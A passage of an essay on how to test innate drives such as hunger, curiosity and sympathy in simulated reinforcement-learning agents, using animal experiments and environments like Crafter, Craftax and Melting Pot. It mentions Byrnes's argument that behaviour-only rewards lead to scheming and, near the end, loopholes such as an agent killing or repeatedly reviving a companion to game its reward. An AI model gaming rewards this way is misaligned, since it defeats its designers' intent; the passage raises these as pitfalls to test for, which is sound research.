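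To represent a friend's distress, Byrnes would start from the agent's own distress. A person has a predictor that learns when to cringe, for instance when someone punches them in the stomach. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with the thought of being punched oneself, so it should produce a weaker cringe signal. An innate circuit can treat this weaker signal as evidence about how somebody else feels, and could use it for compassion, envy or pleasure at a rival's pain. In code, caring about a friend and enjoying the friend's misery might differ only by a minus sign. Byrnes admits that he is skipping over some problems with these signals, which he expects to be solvable.

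### Behaviorist and non-behaviorist rewards

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. He considers almost every reward function in the published literature behaviorist, and argues that such rewards eventually lead to scheming. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. For example, a person may feel good on realising that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, although only their thoughts have changed. Byrnes thinks human social and moral drives work this way, with innate circuits that use a rudimentary form of interpretability (working out what a neural network represents).

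Hunger is a behaviorist drive by this definition, even though it is inside the agent's body. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) treats signals from the body as part of the environment, since an agent can change them only by acting. Byrnes gives curiosity as an example of a non-behaviorist reward, but whether it is one depends on how the programmer writes it. A prediction-error bonus requires access to what the agent has learned. Metoyer's novelty bonus only counts views, so an outside observer could compute it.

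Many toy agents are too simple to test non-behaviorist social drives. Metoyer's agent has a small network that receives the current view and the current needs. It has no memory, so once a spider or a friend is out of view, the agent has no thought about it that a reward function could use. Testing concern for an absent friend requires an agent that can keep track of things it can't see. The agents in *Empathic Coupling* have a recurrent network, which provides memory. The test also requires a learned predictor whose output the reward code can read, a crude detector to train that predictor, and a rule for when the training applies.

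Byrnes's version of compassion also requires the agent to represent its own distress and its friend's in overlapping ways. A typical grid-world agent receives its own hunger as a separate number and sees its friend as a coloured square. Nothing in that design makes the two representations overlap, so the agent's failure to develop compassion would not be evidence against the drive.

If an agent has all these parts, an experimenter can check the code by changing what the agent believes while keeping the world the same. For example, the friend could be in a closed room with food in one corner, and the agent could look in through a window that shows the food in one run and through a window that doesn't in the other. The friend eats well in both runs, so a reward that depends on its actual hunger will be the same in each. A working non-behaviorist drive should produce a penalty in the second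 run, where the agent thinks its friend is starving. If it doesn't, there is no point in training the agent for a million steps to test whether it becomes kind.

### What aintelope planned and what its members published

In 2022 a group of volunteers started a project called aintelope to build agents according to Byrnes's framework. Their announcement, *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"*, says they had already written a toy world and a simple reinforcement learning agent, and kept the code private. They had also collected more than 60 candidate instincts, from neuroscience and other sources, to implement and experiment with.

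*aintelope project update*, a status report from early 2024, describes work in 2023 on a simulated savanna, agents with several instincts, and maps showing where an agent finds reward. It gives no experimental results. Volunteers did all the project's work until September 2023, when the Foresight Institute began funding two members, Joel Pyykkö and Roland Pihlakas, for six months.

The benchmarks in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* are the closest thing to published results. Pyykkö co-authored the paper's first four versions, some of the funding came through aintelope's non-profit company, and several other members contributed code. The eight main environments cover dangers, food, drink, gold, silver and sharing, on a grid that is five squares by five inside the walls. The agent's observations include its bodily needs. The scores below are averages from maps that changed between training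 and testing. The DQN column shows results for a standard algorithm that learns a value for each action, using the simplest of the three networks tried and about a million training steps per trial.

| Environment | Random actions | DQN | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with no limit on eating | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with penalties for too little and too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
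| Food and drink, with the same penalties | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| One food square that two agents share | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN can clearly find food and eat it, but it does no better than a random agent when eating too much or too little loses points. Keeping the same map for training and testing raises its score in the one-need task only to −72.91. The handwritten rules show that a good score is possible, so DQN's failure may come from the learning algorithm, the amount of training or the way the rewards combine. The averages don't show whether the agents starved or overate. Tests of a homeostatic drive would benefit from including a handwritten agent, because without one it would be hard to tell a drive that can't be satisfied from a learner that has failed.

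*BioBlue* uses no map. Two small language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to keep a number near 100 by choosing how much to consume at each of 100 steps, while random changes pushed the number up and down. They earned a point per unit consumed, but lost 10 points per unit of distance from the target whenever they were more than 10 away. Both models mostly succeeded with one such number, but with two independent numbers they often did well for a while and then drove one of them far above its target. At step 99 of one run, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points by consuming 325 units of one resource, but lost about 110,000 points because that resource's number was 10,984 above its target.

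Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out these patterns by hand from ten runs per model and gave no failure rates, so it is hard to say how common the patterns are. The models read their rewards as text and could adjust within a run, but nobody trained them on those rewards, so the experiment doesn't test a drive as a reward function that trains an agent. The models' failure is evidence about how well they pursue a bounded goal described to them.

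The sharing task comes closest to testing a social drive. An agent scores a point for cooperation when it lets the other agent eat, regardless of what it believes about that agent. All the other scores in the two sets of benchmarks also depend only on bodies, actions and resources, so they test behaviorist drives.

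## Checking a drive against animal experiments

Animal experiments can help show whether a behaviour needs an innate drive, and they provide measurements for a simulated agent to match. A laboratory animal has drives that kept its ancestors alive and a brain that learns from them, and experimenters can watch the results over its whole life. A simulated agent has only the drives that somebody wrote for it, and most toy agents run for a few hundred steps at a time. But nobody can read an animal's reward function, so anyone who wants to copy a drive has to infer it from behaviour and brain recordings.

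### Innate or learned

In the nineteenth century, Douglas Spalding tried to separate instinct from learning by depriving young animals of certain experiences and observing which behaviours still appeared. The psychologist Gregory Kohn credits him with making the study of instinct experimental rather than observational. Byrnes relies partly on the same method in an argument with Cannell about human drives. People do many things that tend to give them more options later, such as seeking status. They might do so because of an innate drive, because it has benefited them before, or because they have worked out or heard that it will. Byrnes lists five kinds of evidence that can favour the innate explanation.

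The most direct evidence comes from animals too young or too simple to have reasoned their way to a behaviour. Young mice that have never seen a bird reliably run the first time a bird-like shape approaches. *Experiment explores innate visual behavior in mice* (2013) describes a simple visual stimulus that Caltech researchers developed to trigger this escape in the laboratory. Queen Mary University of London's *Chicks born with ability to distinguish and avoid different dangers* reports that chicks also seem to be born with more than one defence, fleeing or freezing depending on the threat.

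Byrnes also looks for behaviour whose benefits come too late for trial and error to explain it. Many young animals play-fight, and the benefit is presumably that they fight better as adults. His third kind of evidence is heritability. An innate drive would easily explain why people's genes affect how much they care about status. The fourth is behaviour that persists where it is useless, such as anger at a fictional character. The last is a link to involuntary reactions or to the hypothalamus and brainstem. For example, humans laugh when they play, and rats without a cortex still play with each other.

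Cannell objects that general curiosity and a wish for control can produce many of these behaviours without a separate drive for each. His dog and cat play a chasing game that usually ends with the dog pinning the cat. He thinks the cat runs because it has learned that being pinned leaves it with few options. He accepts that the animals' restraint, such as the cat keeping its claws partly in, needs a more specific explanation. As for heritability, genes could set the balance between curiosity and the wish for control, and children with different balances might learn to care about status to different degrees.

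Byrnes replies that a baby animal can't calculate what will be useful later. Flapping is equally useless to newborn bats and newborn humans, but he says only the bats do it constantly. Cannell expects an agent that maximises its options to flap if it has a bat's body and flail if it has a baby's. A simulation could test this by giving a bat's body and a baby's body the same learning algorithm and empowerment reward. If only the agent in the bat's body flapped, we would not need a special drive to explain why bats flap, although they might still have one.

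Cannell's objection is strongest against the evidence from play and heritability. It is weak against the evidence from the mouse, and he agrees that the mouse's escape from the shape is mostly innate. But he attributes the escape to built-in knowledge about what to value and do, which isn't the same as a reward. A circuit that makes the mouse run doesn't have to teach it anything. To show that the shape also acts as a punishment, an experimenter could test whether the mouse learns something new because of it, such as avoiding the corner where the shape appears.

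Innate behaviour can also change with experience. Neuroscience News' *The Flexibility of Innate Behavior* describes experiments in which mice quickly learned that looming shapes were harmless and stopped fleeing from them, sometimes for weeks, but still fled from threatening sounds. UCLA's *Nature or nurture innate social behaviors in the mouse brain* (2017) covers a Caltech finding that male mice's instincts to mate with females and attack other males are less fixed than neuroscientists had assumed. An experimenter looking for an innate response therefore needs to know the animal's history, and ideally to control it from birth.

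### Raising chicks and agents in the same room

Chicks are well suited to these experiments because they can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so researchers can control everything they see. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), researchers hatched eggs in darkness, wore night-vision goggles to carry the chicks to their chambers, and raised each chick alone with virtual objects on two screens. The chicks ate grain because a heap of grain, unlike an object, doesn't keep a fixed shape. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists several abilities that chicks develop after seeing only one object, including recognising it from new angles.

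In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) built virtual copies of such chambers and raised artificial agents in them. The chicks had spent their first week with a single object that rocked through 60 degrees. The agents spent a million steps with the same object, and each agent's only reward was one of three curiosity bonuses. Pak and colleagues then stopped the agents' learning, to imitate the end of the chicks' imprinting period, and compared the test results of 312 agents with data from 23 chicks.

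All the chicks imprinted on the object, meaning that they preferred to be near it, but only 37 per cent of the agents did. When the other screen was blank, the chicks spent an average of 88 per cent of their time beside the object, compared with 59 per cent for the agents. In a harder test, one screen showed the familiar object from new angles and the other showed a new object from the old angle. 87 per cent of the chicks recognised their object, compared with 5 per cent of the agents. Another 21 per cent of the agents preferred the new object, which looked more like what they had seen before.

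After similar early experience, the chicks turned out similar, but the agents differed widely even when they had the same drive and learning algorithm. Some of the agents' differences must come from their random starting weights and from where they happened to wander. A designer who trained one agent and saw it imprint could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the drive. Drive tests therefore need many agents and should report how many succeeded as well as the average.

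The comparison doesn't show what the agents lacked. Their visual networks were small, but Pak and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar networks learned to recognise objects across angles in these environments. The drive may be part of the problem. The rocking object is the most novel thing in a bare chamber, but in a room full of new objects a curious agent would have reason to leave it, while an imprinted chick should stay. One could rerun the tests with curiosity replaced by the gosling-style drive from the previous section, which uses a crude detector to train a predictor for a limited time.

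### Virtual fish and flies

Two later studies compared simulated agents with animals' brain activity as well as their behaviour. Zebrafish larvae try to swim against moving stripes that make them feel carried backwards. If an experimenter holds a larva's head still, swimming changes nothing, and the larva gives up for a while before trying again. Because the larvae are transparent, researchers could record from almost the whole brain during this behaviour.

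Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, put a simulated swimmer with five joints in the same situation. Their new drive, 3M-Progress, uses two world models. The agent learns one while swimming freely, and the experimenters then freeze it. It learns the other with its head fixed. The mismatch is the difference between the two models' predictions, and the reward, apart from a penalty for effort, is

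reward = |running average of the mismatch − mismatch now|

Suppose the agent has been resting and the average mismatch is 0. When it starts swimming, the old model predicts movement and the new one doesn't. If the mismatch is 0.5, the agent earns 0.5 points. The reward then shrinks as the average rises toward 0.5, until the agent can earn more by stopping. The drive therefore rewards switching between effort and rest.

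Keller and colleagues measured the correlation between the agents' and the fish's swimming effort around these switches. They also paired each recorded brain cell with the unit in the agent's network whose activity was most similar. 3M-Progress gave the best match on both measures and captured nearly all the brain activity that any model could be expected to explain. Agents given one of four existing curiosity rewards ended up either swimming or resting all the time. But 3M-Progress was designed with the fish in mind. Its mismatch signal corresponds to neurons that signal failed swimming, and its running average corresponds to glial cells (non-neuronal brain cells) that add up those signals. A close fit is less surprising for a drive modelled on a known circuit than for one designed independently.

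*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 existing drives in a simulated fruit fly, using the same body, network and training for each. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. It trained for 50 million choices, about 58 days of simulated time, in arenas with obstacles and smells. The researchers then froze what it had learned and tested it in darkness on a virtual ball, in nine half-hour runs, to match recordings of nine real flies.

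In real flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicts whether the next turn will be left or right, 8 to 15 seconds ahead. The researchers tried to predict the agents' turns the same way. They also tried to predict turns from speed and direction of movement alone, since an animal that always circles left is easy to predict without looking at its brain. Random guessing would be right half the time.

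| | Correct from internal activity | Correct from movement alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

Only these two drives came close to the flies or exceeded them on both measures. Nine of the 20 produced agents that never turned or turned only one way. Never Give Up is a curiosity method. DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", gives the agent a random label at the start of a run and pays it at each step

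reward = log q(label | what the agent senses) − log π(action | what it senses, label)

A second network estimates q, the probability of the correct label given what the agent senses. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the reward rises by about 2.2. The second term rewards unpredictable actions. The agent learns a recognisably different way of moving for each label.

Kutscher and colleagues conclude that DIAYN fits best, although Never Give Up is closer to the flies on the raw percentages. DIAYN's advantage comes from the ratio and two other comparisons. Its nine labels produced a range of left and right preferences similar to the range across individual flies. Patterns in its network also correlated with turning (0.15) and forward speed (0.41). The corresponding correlations were 0.19 and 0.43 in the flies, and 0.02 and 0.11 in an untrained network.

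The result is mixed evidence for Cannell's view. Four of the 20 drives tested were versions of empowerment, and none was among the best two. But DIAYN extends empowerment from single actions to whole strategies. All 20 drives were general, so the experiment can't show that flies lack the more specific drives that Byrnes expects.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Even a perfect match would not show that the animal has the agent's drive. The mouse in the corridor earned 1 point for food at the right-hand end. A second mouse might get nothing for food but lose 0.1 points on every step until it reaches the right-hand end, where the run stops. Both will learn to walk right. The first mouse's values for the left and middle squares approach 0.9 and 1, and the second's approach −0.19 and −0.1. Both pairs rise towards the right, so a measure based on correlation would hardly distinguish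 the two value functions. To tell the mice apart, an experimenter could move the food to the left-hand square and still stop the run at the right-hand end.

In the zebrafish study, Keller and colleagues first taught the agent to swim by rewarding it for getting close to a target, and then fixed its head. Real larvae swim to avoid drifting backwards. The researchers argue that this difference doesn't matter for their purpose, because in both cases swimming forward cancels the movement of the stripes and the world model learns the same thing. It would matter to someone trying to copy the larva's drive, because an agent that seeks a target might follow it downstream.

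Some measures are even weaker. In the fly study, untrained networks with no drive came close to the flies' average preference for left or right. Brain recordings rule out more candidates, but they don't identify the reward. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured a population of flies with varied exploration habits. If so, DIAYN might describe what evolution selected for, and an individual fly could be born with its habit and never receive a DIAYN reward. A programmer who used DIAYN as an innate drive would then be giving the agent a drive that flies don't have.

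### A sudden need for salt

Changing an animal's needs can reveal more than watching it behave normally. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, taught rats that a metal lever, appearing with a sound, predicted a disgustingly salty solution in their mouths. A second lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

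The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out that laboratory rats almost never experience this state because their food contains plenty of salt. The next day the levers appeared without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They still ignored the third lever, and their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase. Once their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution again.

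The learning rule from the corridor can't produce this. Suppose salt gives a reward of −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the lever's value is about −0.99. In the test, the levers appeared without salt, so the reward was 0. The lever's value would still be −0.99 at the first presentation and would rise only to −0.35 after ten. Even if salt had come with the lever and was now worth +1, an agent would need to taste it seven times before the lever's value became positive.

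Homeostatic reward solves only part of the problem. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to salt by making the reward for the taste depend on need. This fits recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, where the taste of salt lowered dopamine neuron activity below its usual level in normal rats and raised it well above that level in depleted ones. But the rats with the lever approached it before tasting anything. An agent could also receive its salt need as an input, but if that need had always been zero in training, the agent would have had no chance to learn what salt was worth when it was needed.

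A world model can predict that salt will follow the lever, but a value function trained only on past rewards will still rate salt as bad. Something has to evaluate the predicted taste using the body's present state, which is roughly what Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rat's brain does. In code, this could be a learned predictor like the one in Byrnes's spider example:

reward = predicted salt × present worth of salt

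If the predictor outputs 0.9 when the lever appears, the reward is −0.9 for a rat with enough salt and +0.9 for a rat that needs it, and the reward changes sign without any new learning.

It isn't clear how far this result extends. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes salt as the only food its researchers know of that can switch between punishment and reward in this way. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that earlier training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find a lever attractive. However, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports similar changes in actions that rats had learned would bring salt, and these rats had also never been short of it.

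The experiment gives designers a reason not to assume that an agent will keep behaving as it did in training. An agent built like the rat could start pursuing something it had always avoided as soon as one of its needs reached a level it had never experienced. The experiment is also easy to copy in a small simulation. The experimenter would keep one need at zero throughout training, teach the agent that a cue predicts the resource that meets that need, then raise the need and show the cue alone. An agent that learns only from past rewards should keep avoiding the cue, while one that applies its drives to predictions should approach it the first time. Devaluation tests on artificial agents are similar, but they make an outcome less valuable after training.

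## Choosing or building the test environment

The agent's environment limits what an experimenter can learn about a drive. Robinson and Berridge could see their rats' response to the salt lever change only because they could deprive the rats of sodium. Researchers built most existing test environments to measure how capable learning algorithms are, so anyone testing a drive usually has to adapt one.

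### Single rooms and survival worlds

MiniGrid, which Metoyer used to test needs for exploring and opening doors, is among the smallest environments. *BabyAI* (2018), a study of language learning built on MiniGrid, lists MiniGrid's objects as walls, doors, keys, balls, boxes and goal squares. Most tasks generate a new room for each episode. In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks* (2021), an episode lasted at most 100 steps, far fewer than in Metoyer's DoorKey task, and the agent had seven actions. An experimenter can list nearly everything an agent might do in such a room, so it is useful for checking a detector or looking for an obvious loophole. But the room contains very little that an agent could want, and an agent that does nothing is not harmed.

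Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, saw safe environments as a problem for research on built-in drives, because an agent can satisfy some drives there by sitting still. His game Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, is close to a ready-made test for a homeostatic drive because an agent that sits still will die. The player's food, water and rest levels fall over time, and it loses health when any of them reaches zero. More zombies appear at night. Each episode has a new map of 64 by 64 squares and lasts up to 10,000 steps. The agent sees only a few squares in each direction, so it has to remember where it found water.

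The original Crafter is slow. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote it as Craftax-Classic, which runs entirely on a graphics processor. They also made Craftax, a much larger game with nine floors, 19 kinds of creature, potions whose effects change from one episode to the next, and episodes that can last 100,000 steps. They measured training speeds in several worlds on the same computer, and the last column of this table is calculated from their best speeds.

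| World | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 41 minutes |
| Craftax | 266,961 | 62 minutes |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | 5,628 | 2 days |
| Crafter, original version | 1,580 | 7 days |
| Minecraft | 133 | 87 days |

The Minecraft figure is generous because it comes from agents that acted at random and learned nothing. Minecraft offers three dimensions and practically endless maps, and agents have become better at it since 2021, when Hafner called it too complex for the methods of the time. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) cites a system from 2023 that advanced through the game's sequence of tools. Minecraft could serve as a last check on a drive that has done well elsewhere, but it is too slow for the dozens of runs that a drive test needs. So many runs are needed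 because Pak and colleagues' simulated chicks turned out so differently under the same drive.

Crafter and Craftax are both still in use in 2026. *EMemBench* (2026) tests the memory of vision-language models in Crafter, and *CODE-SHARP* (2026) uses Craftax to study agents that keep discovering new skills. Craftax is hard, and in *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues report that the best agent they knew of averaged 18 per cent of the maximum reward. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), an agent trained for a billion steps in the smaller Craftax-Classic made a wooden pickaxe practically every time and a stone one 91 per cent of the time, but never an iron one. Even a good drive would have no effect on this agent if it responded only to something that can't be reached without an iron pickaxe.

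XLand2, described by Hughes and colleagues, is a three-dimensional world from Google DeepMind with 25 billion possible combinations of landscape and game rules. XLand-MiniGrid is an open, grid-based version of XLand. According to Matthews and colleagues, each of its levels is much simpler than a game of Craftax, but the levels differ far more from one another. Craftax is therefore better for studying what a drive does over a long life under one set of rules, while XLand-MiniGrid is better for testing whether the drive's effects persist when the rules change.

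### Worlds with other agents

Testing a social drive requires an environment with more than one agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) provides more than 50 small multi-agent worlds and over 250 test scenarios, many of which mix cooperation with competition. The worlds in the first version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had between two and sixteen players. Agents train together in a world for as long as the researcher likes (a billion steps each in the 2022 experiments) and are then tested in the same world with agents they did not train with. In some scenarios a few unfamiliar agents join a group of trained agents, and in others a trained agent joins a group of unfamiliar ones.

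This design helps distinguish caring about others from learned reciprocity, which many tests of social drives would otherwise confuse. An agent that shares food with the partners it trained with may care about them, or it may have learned that they share in return. With strangers, it has no such history to rely on. However, Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the trained agents, so a generous agent could score poorly. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring how the strangers fare, as a sign of how the agents might affect people. This secondary measure would be the important one for a test of sympathy.

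Melting Pot was still used in 2025. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trained agents on five of its games and tested them on a sixth. *SocialJax* (2025) provides social dilemmas written in JAX, the software that made Craftax fast. In these dilemmas, selfish choices leave the whole group worse off. Al Omari and colleagues also used JAX to build two multi-agent versions of Craftax. In the more cooperative one, Craftax-Coop, a miner, a forager and a warrior depend on each other to survive. A training run of 250 million steps takes 52 minutes.

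### Nurseries, ecosystems and generated worlds

Some drives, such as the gosling's drive to imprint, are supposed to work only at a certain age. Testing them requires a world in which the agent grows up. Pak and colleagues' virtual chick chambers are a simple example. MIMo, an open-source simulated infant, has two eyes, touch-sensitive skin and a sense of balance, and a 2025 version grows from a newborn into a two-year-old. An experimenter could use it to test whether a drive has the same effect before and after the agent can walk. An environment for testing attachment also needs a caregiver that responds to the infant, and the experimenter has to program or train that caregiver too.

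Evolving ecosystems have no reward function. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a Harvard project in which 10,000 agents live on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid. They must find food and water to survive and reproduce, and they change only through random mutation. Where food was far from water, agents with good sensors evolved to make long journeys between the two. Runs can last millions of steps. Researchers can't use a world like this to test what a drive teaches an agent, because the agents don't learn from reward. They could instead give the agents a drive whose strength mutates and see whether the drive spreads or disappears. But this would test whether the drive helps agents reproduce, which may be very different from what a designer wants.

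In the newest kind of sandbox, a neural network trained on video, rather than a game program, generates each frame in response to the agent's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, builds such worlds from a text description, runs at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for a few minutes. The worlds can vary enormously, but at that speed one copy would need about 16 months to generate a billion frames. Drives are also harder to test in such a world. It may show a hungry child, but no variable stores how hungry the child is, so the experimenter has to judge from the pictures, as the agent does.

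### Open-endedness and its price

Researchers often call the richer worlds open-ended. Hughes and colleagues define the term from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. The system is open-ended if its products keep being both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's average error in predicting product T after seeing everything up to product t. The two conditions are then:

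novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

There is always a later pattern that is harder to predict, and watching for longer always helps the observer predict it. Television static soon stops being novel, because once the observer has learned that all patterns are equally likely, no later pattern is harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is always novel, but watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

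In a drive test, the observer is the experimenter and the products are the agent's successive ways of behaving. An agent in Crafter might learn to drink, then dig a tunnel to sleep in, then plant a garden. The agent would be open-ended as long as the experimenter kept seeing new behaviour that made sense given its earlier behaviour. No existing agent does this forever. Hughes and colleagues say that AdA, an agent trained in XLand2, produced less and less novelty after about a month, because of limits in both its tasks and its neural network.

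The total score on a fixed task shows whether a drive helps with that task, but it may not reveal how the drive changes an agent's behavior. Matthews and colleagues tested three curiosity bonuses in Craftax by adding them to the usual reward, and none improved the score. One of them, E3B, rewards an agent for getting away from what it has already seen in the current episode. It lowered the score significantly, but its agents were the best at growing and eating plants, which the highest-scoring agents ignored entirely.

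A drive's effects are easier to see when the agent has no task. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, trained agents in Craftax-Classic on curiosity alone. A network learns to recognise which later situations tend to follow from an earlier one. The agent earns more reward when it reaches a situation that the network would not have matched with its starting point. Random static does not raise this reward, because it contains nothing that helps the network match situations. The agent's only reason to make a pickaxe is that making one leads to unpredictable situations.

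The experimenter then has to decide what counts as a good result. Crafter has a list of 22 achievements, such as drinking, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond, and it can be scored without rewarding the agent for any of them. Hafner combines the success rates s₁ to s₂₂, in per cent, into one score:

score = exp(average of ln(1 + s)) − 1

Suppose there were only two achievements, and an agent managed one 90 per cent of the time and the other 0 per cent. Its score would be 8.5. Raising the 90 to 95 would bring the score to 8.8, while raising the 0 to 1 would bring it to 12.5. This scoring makes sense for curiosity, where trying something once is a success. It would be a poor choice for sympathy, because a single accidental rescue would count for more than a real improvement in an agent that often helps.

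In Hafner's experiments with the game Crafter, human experts scored 50.5 per cent and the best agent trained on the game's reward scored 10 per cent. Two kinds of curious agent, trained without that reward, scored 2.0 and 2.1 per cent, and an agent acting at random scored 1.6 per cent. The curious agents had only a million steps, so perhaps they had learned little. They may also have learned things that aren't on Crafter's list of achievements. The list doesn't include helping somebody, since the player is alone.

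Rich worlds also make results harder to repeat. In Crafter, a single number, the seed, determines all the randomness, so an experimenter can give two agents the same map. But if one agent turns left where the other turns right, they may soon meet different cows and zombies and learn different things. John reports that in the smaller evolving worlds, useful behaviours sometimes appeared and then vanished because of early accidents. The main remedy is to run the experiment many times. Matthews and colleagues trained each of their main agents ten times, which is practical when a run takes an hour.

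### What a drive test needs from its world

The test environment has to contain events that the drive's detector can recognize. Craftax can describe the surroundings to the agent as an image or as a list of labels, and it runs about ten times faster with labels. Labels do little harm to a test of a hunger drive, but they seriously weaken a test of a social drive, because a "teammate" label solves the symbol grounding problem in advance. To test whether an agent can work out which of its learned concepts represent its friends, the experimenter has to use images or remove that label.

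The environment should also contain things that resemble the target without being it, like the magical puppets in the simulated village. Crafter has cows and zombies, but they look quite different from the player. Better decoys would each differ from the target in only one respect, such as a statue that has a friend's shape but never moves.

The agent must be able to satisfy the drive in ways the designer would not want, or the test can't reveal whether it would. Belikov proposes a predator–prey world with this in mind, though he has not yet reported any results from it. It could include a toy that the agent can control completely and a screen of random noise, since an agent rewarded for having predictable effects might play with the toy forever. His remedy is to make energy scarce. Every action uses some up, and a tired agent's movements become weaker and more random. In one version, the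 amount of randomness is

σ = −ln(energy / maximum energy), up to a fixed limit

This is 0 for a rested agent, 0.69 at half energy and 2.3 at a tenth. An agent that won't leave its toy gradually loses control of it, and has to eat to get control back. Belikov recommends repeating the experiment with the effects of tiredness switched off, because hunger could make an agent leave the toy even if its drive is badly designed, which would make the drive look good.

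If the drive is social, the other agents need something to gain or lose. The agent can approach a villager that never gets hungry, but it can't help it. Scripted companions behave the same way in every run, which makes results easier to compare. Companions that learn are more realistic, but they may learn to exploit the agent, for instance by asking for food when they are full. Some companions of either kind are worth reserving for testing, as in Melting Pot.

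Habits need time to form, and the official length of an episode can be misleading. Craftax allows 100,000 steps, but Matthews and colleagues note that episodes tend to last only hundreds, since agents die early. What an agent learns in one life carries over to the next through its network's weights, but its memory of a particular companion normally does not. An experimenter who is interested in friendship may have to remove some of the monsters so that two agents can get to know each other. (Rewards that change during a run require even longer lives.)

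Finally, the experimenter needs a log of the agent's internal needs at every step, which survival worlds make easy. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) lists four in Craftax-Classic: health, food, drink and energy. Crafter also gives the experimenter the full map and the player's position, which the agent can't see. The log should record the reward from each drive separately, because an agent that gives away food when it is hungry has shown much more than one that does so when it is full.

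### A world for testing sympathy

Suppose a drive subtracts 0.1 points at each step where a learned predictor, using only what the agent perceives, estimates that a companion is starving. The designer wants the agent to feed the companion even if it gets nothing in return. Craftax-Coop is the closest match among the worlds above, because its agents can starve, ask for food and give it away. The table compares what the test needs with what the game already has.

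| Requirement | What this test needs | What Craftax-Coop has |
|---|---|---|
| Readable events | Visible signs that the companion is hungry | A reading of teammates' health, and their requests for food |
| Decoys | A figure that looks like the companion but never needs food | None, so the experimenter has to add one |
| Wrong solutions | Chances to walk away from the companion or kill it | Agents can injure each other, but the health reading makes walking away pointless |
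| Other agents | A companion that can't repay a favour | Companions that can repay food with stone or protection |
| Time | Several thousand steps together | Long episodes are possible, but most trained agents die of hunger or thirst |
| Log | Every agent's food, water and health | The program keeps track of all three |

The largest change would be to reward each agent only for its own achievements. In Craftax-Coop, all agents share every reward, so even an agent with no sympathy gains from keeping the others alive. With separate rewards, the forager would still have a selfish reason to feed the warrior, who fights off monsters. The experimenter could therefore add a fourth character that can't fight, build or trade, which the forager would have no selfish reason to feed. If only foragers with the drive feed that character, the drive is probably responsible.

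The agents also have to survive long enough to help anyone. Al Omari and colleagues found that agents performed noticeably better when rewarded 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and penalized 0.1 for each unit lost. This is a simple homeostatic drive, and agents can't exploit it by hoarding because they can carry only a limited amount. In the sympathy test, every agent should have this drive so that the groups differ only in whether they have sympathy.

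A forager might fail to feed anyone because it never learned how to give things away. Al Omari and colleagues tried three learning algorithms. One learned to trade stone for making swords fairly well, one did so less often, and one didn't learn it at all. The best trader, MAPPO, uses a value function that takes in every agent's observations during training, which no brain can do. The most similar algorithm, IPPO, is more brain-like because it trains each agent only on its own experience, but its agents trade less. Before testing sympathy, an experimenter should therefore reward some foragers directly for giving food to the fourth character. If they still can't learn to give, the world or the algorithm needs fixing before the sympathy test.

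The game's rules allow the agent to kill its companion, which would end the hunger penalty. The experimenter should leave this option in and count how often the agent uses it. Craftax-Coop also lets an agent revive a dead teammate by walking up to it and performing an action. A drive that rewarded each rescue, instead of subtracting points for hunger, could therefore produce an agent that repeatedly knocks its teammate down and revives it.

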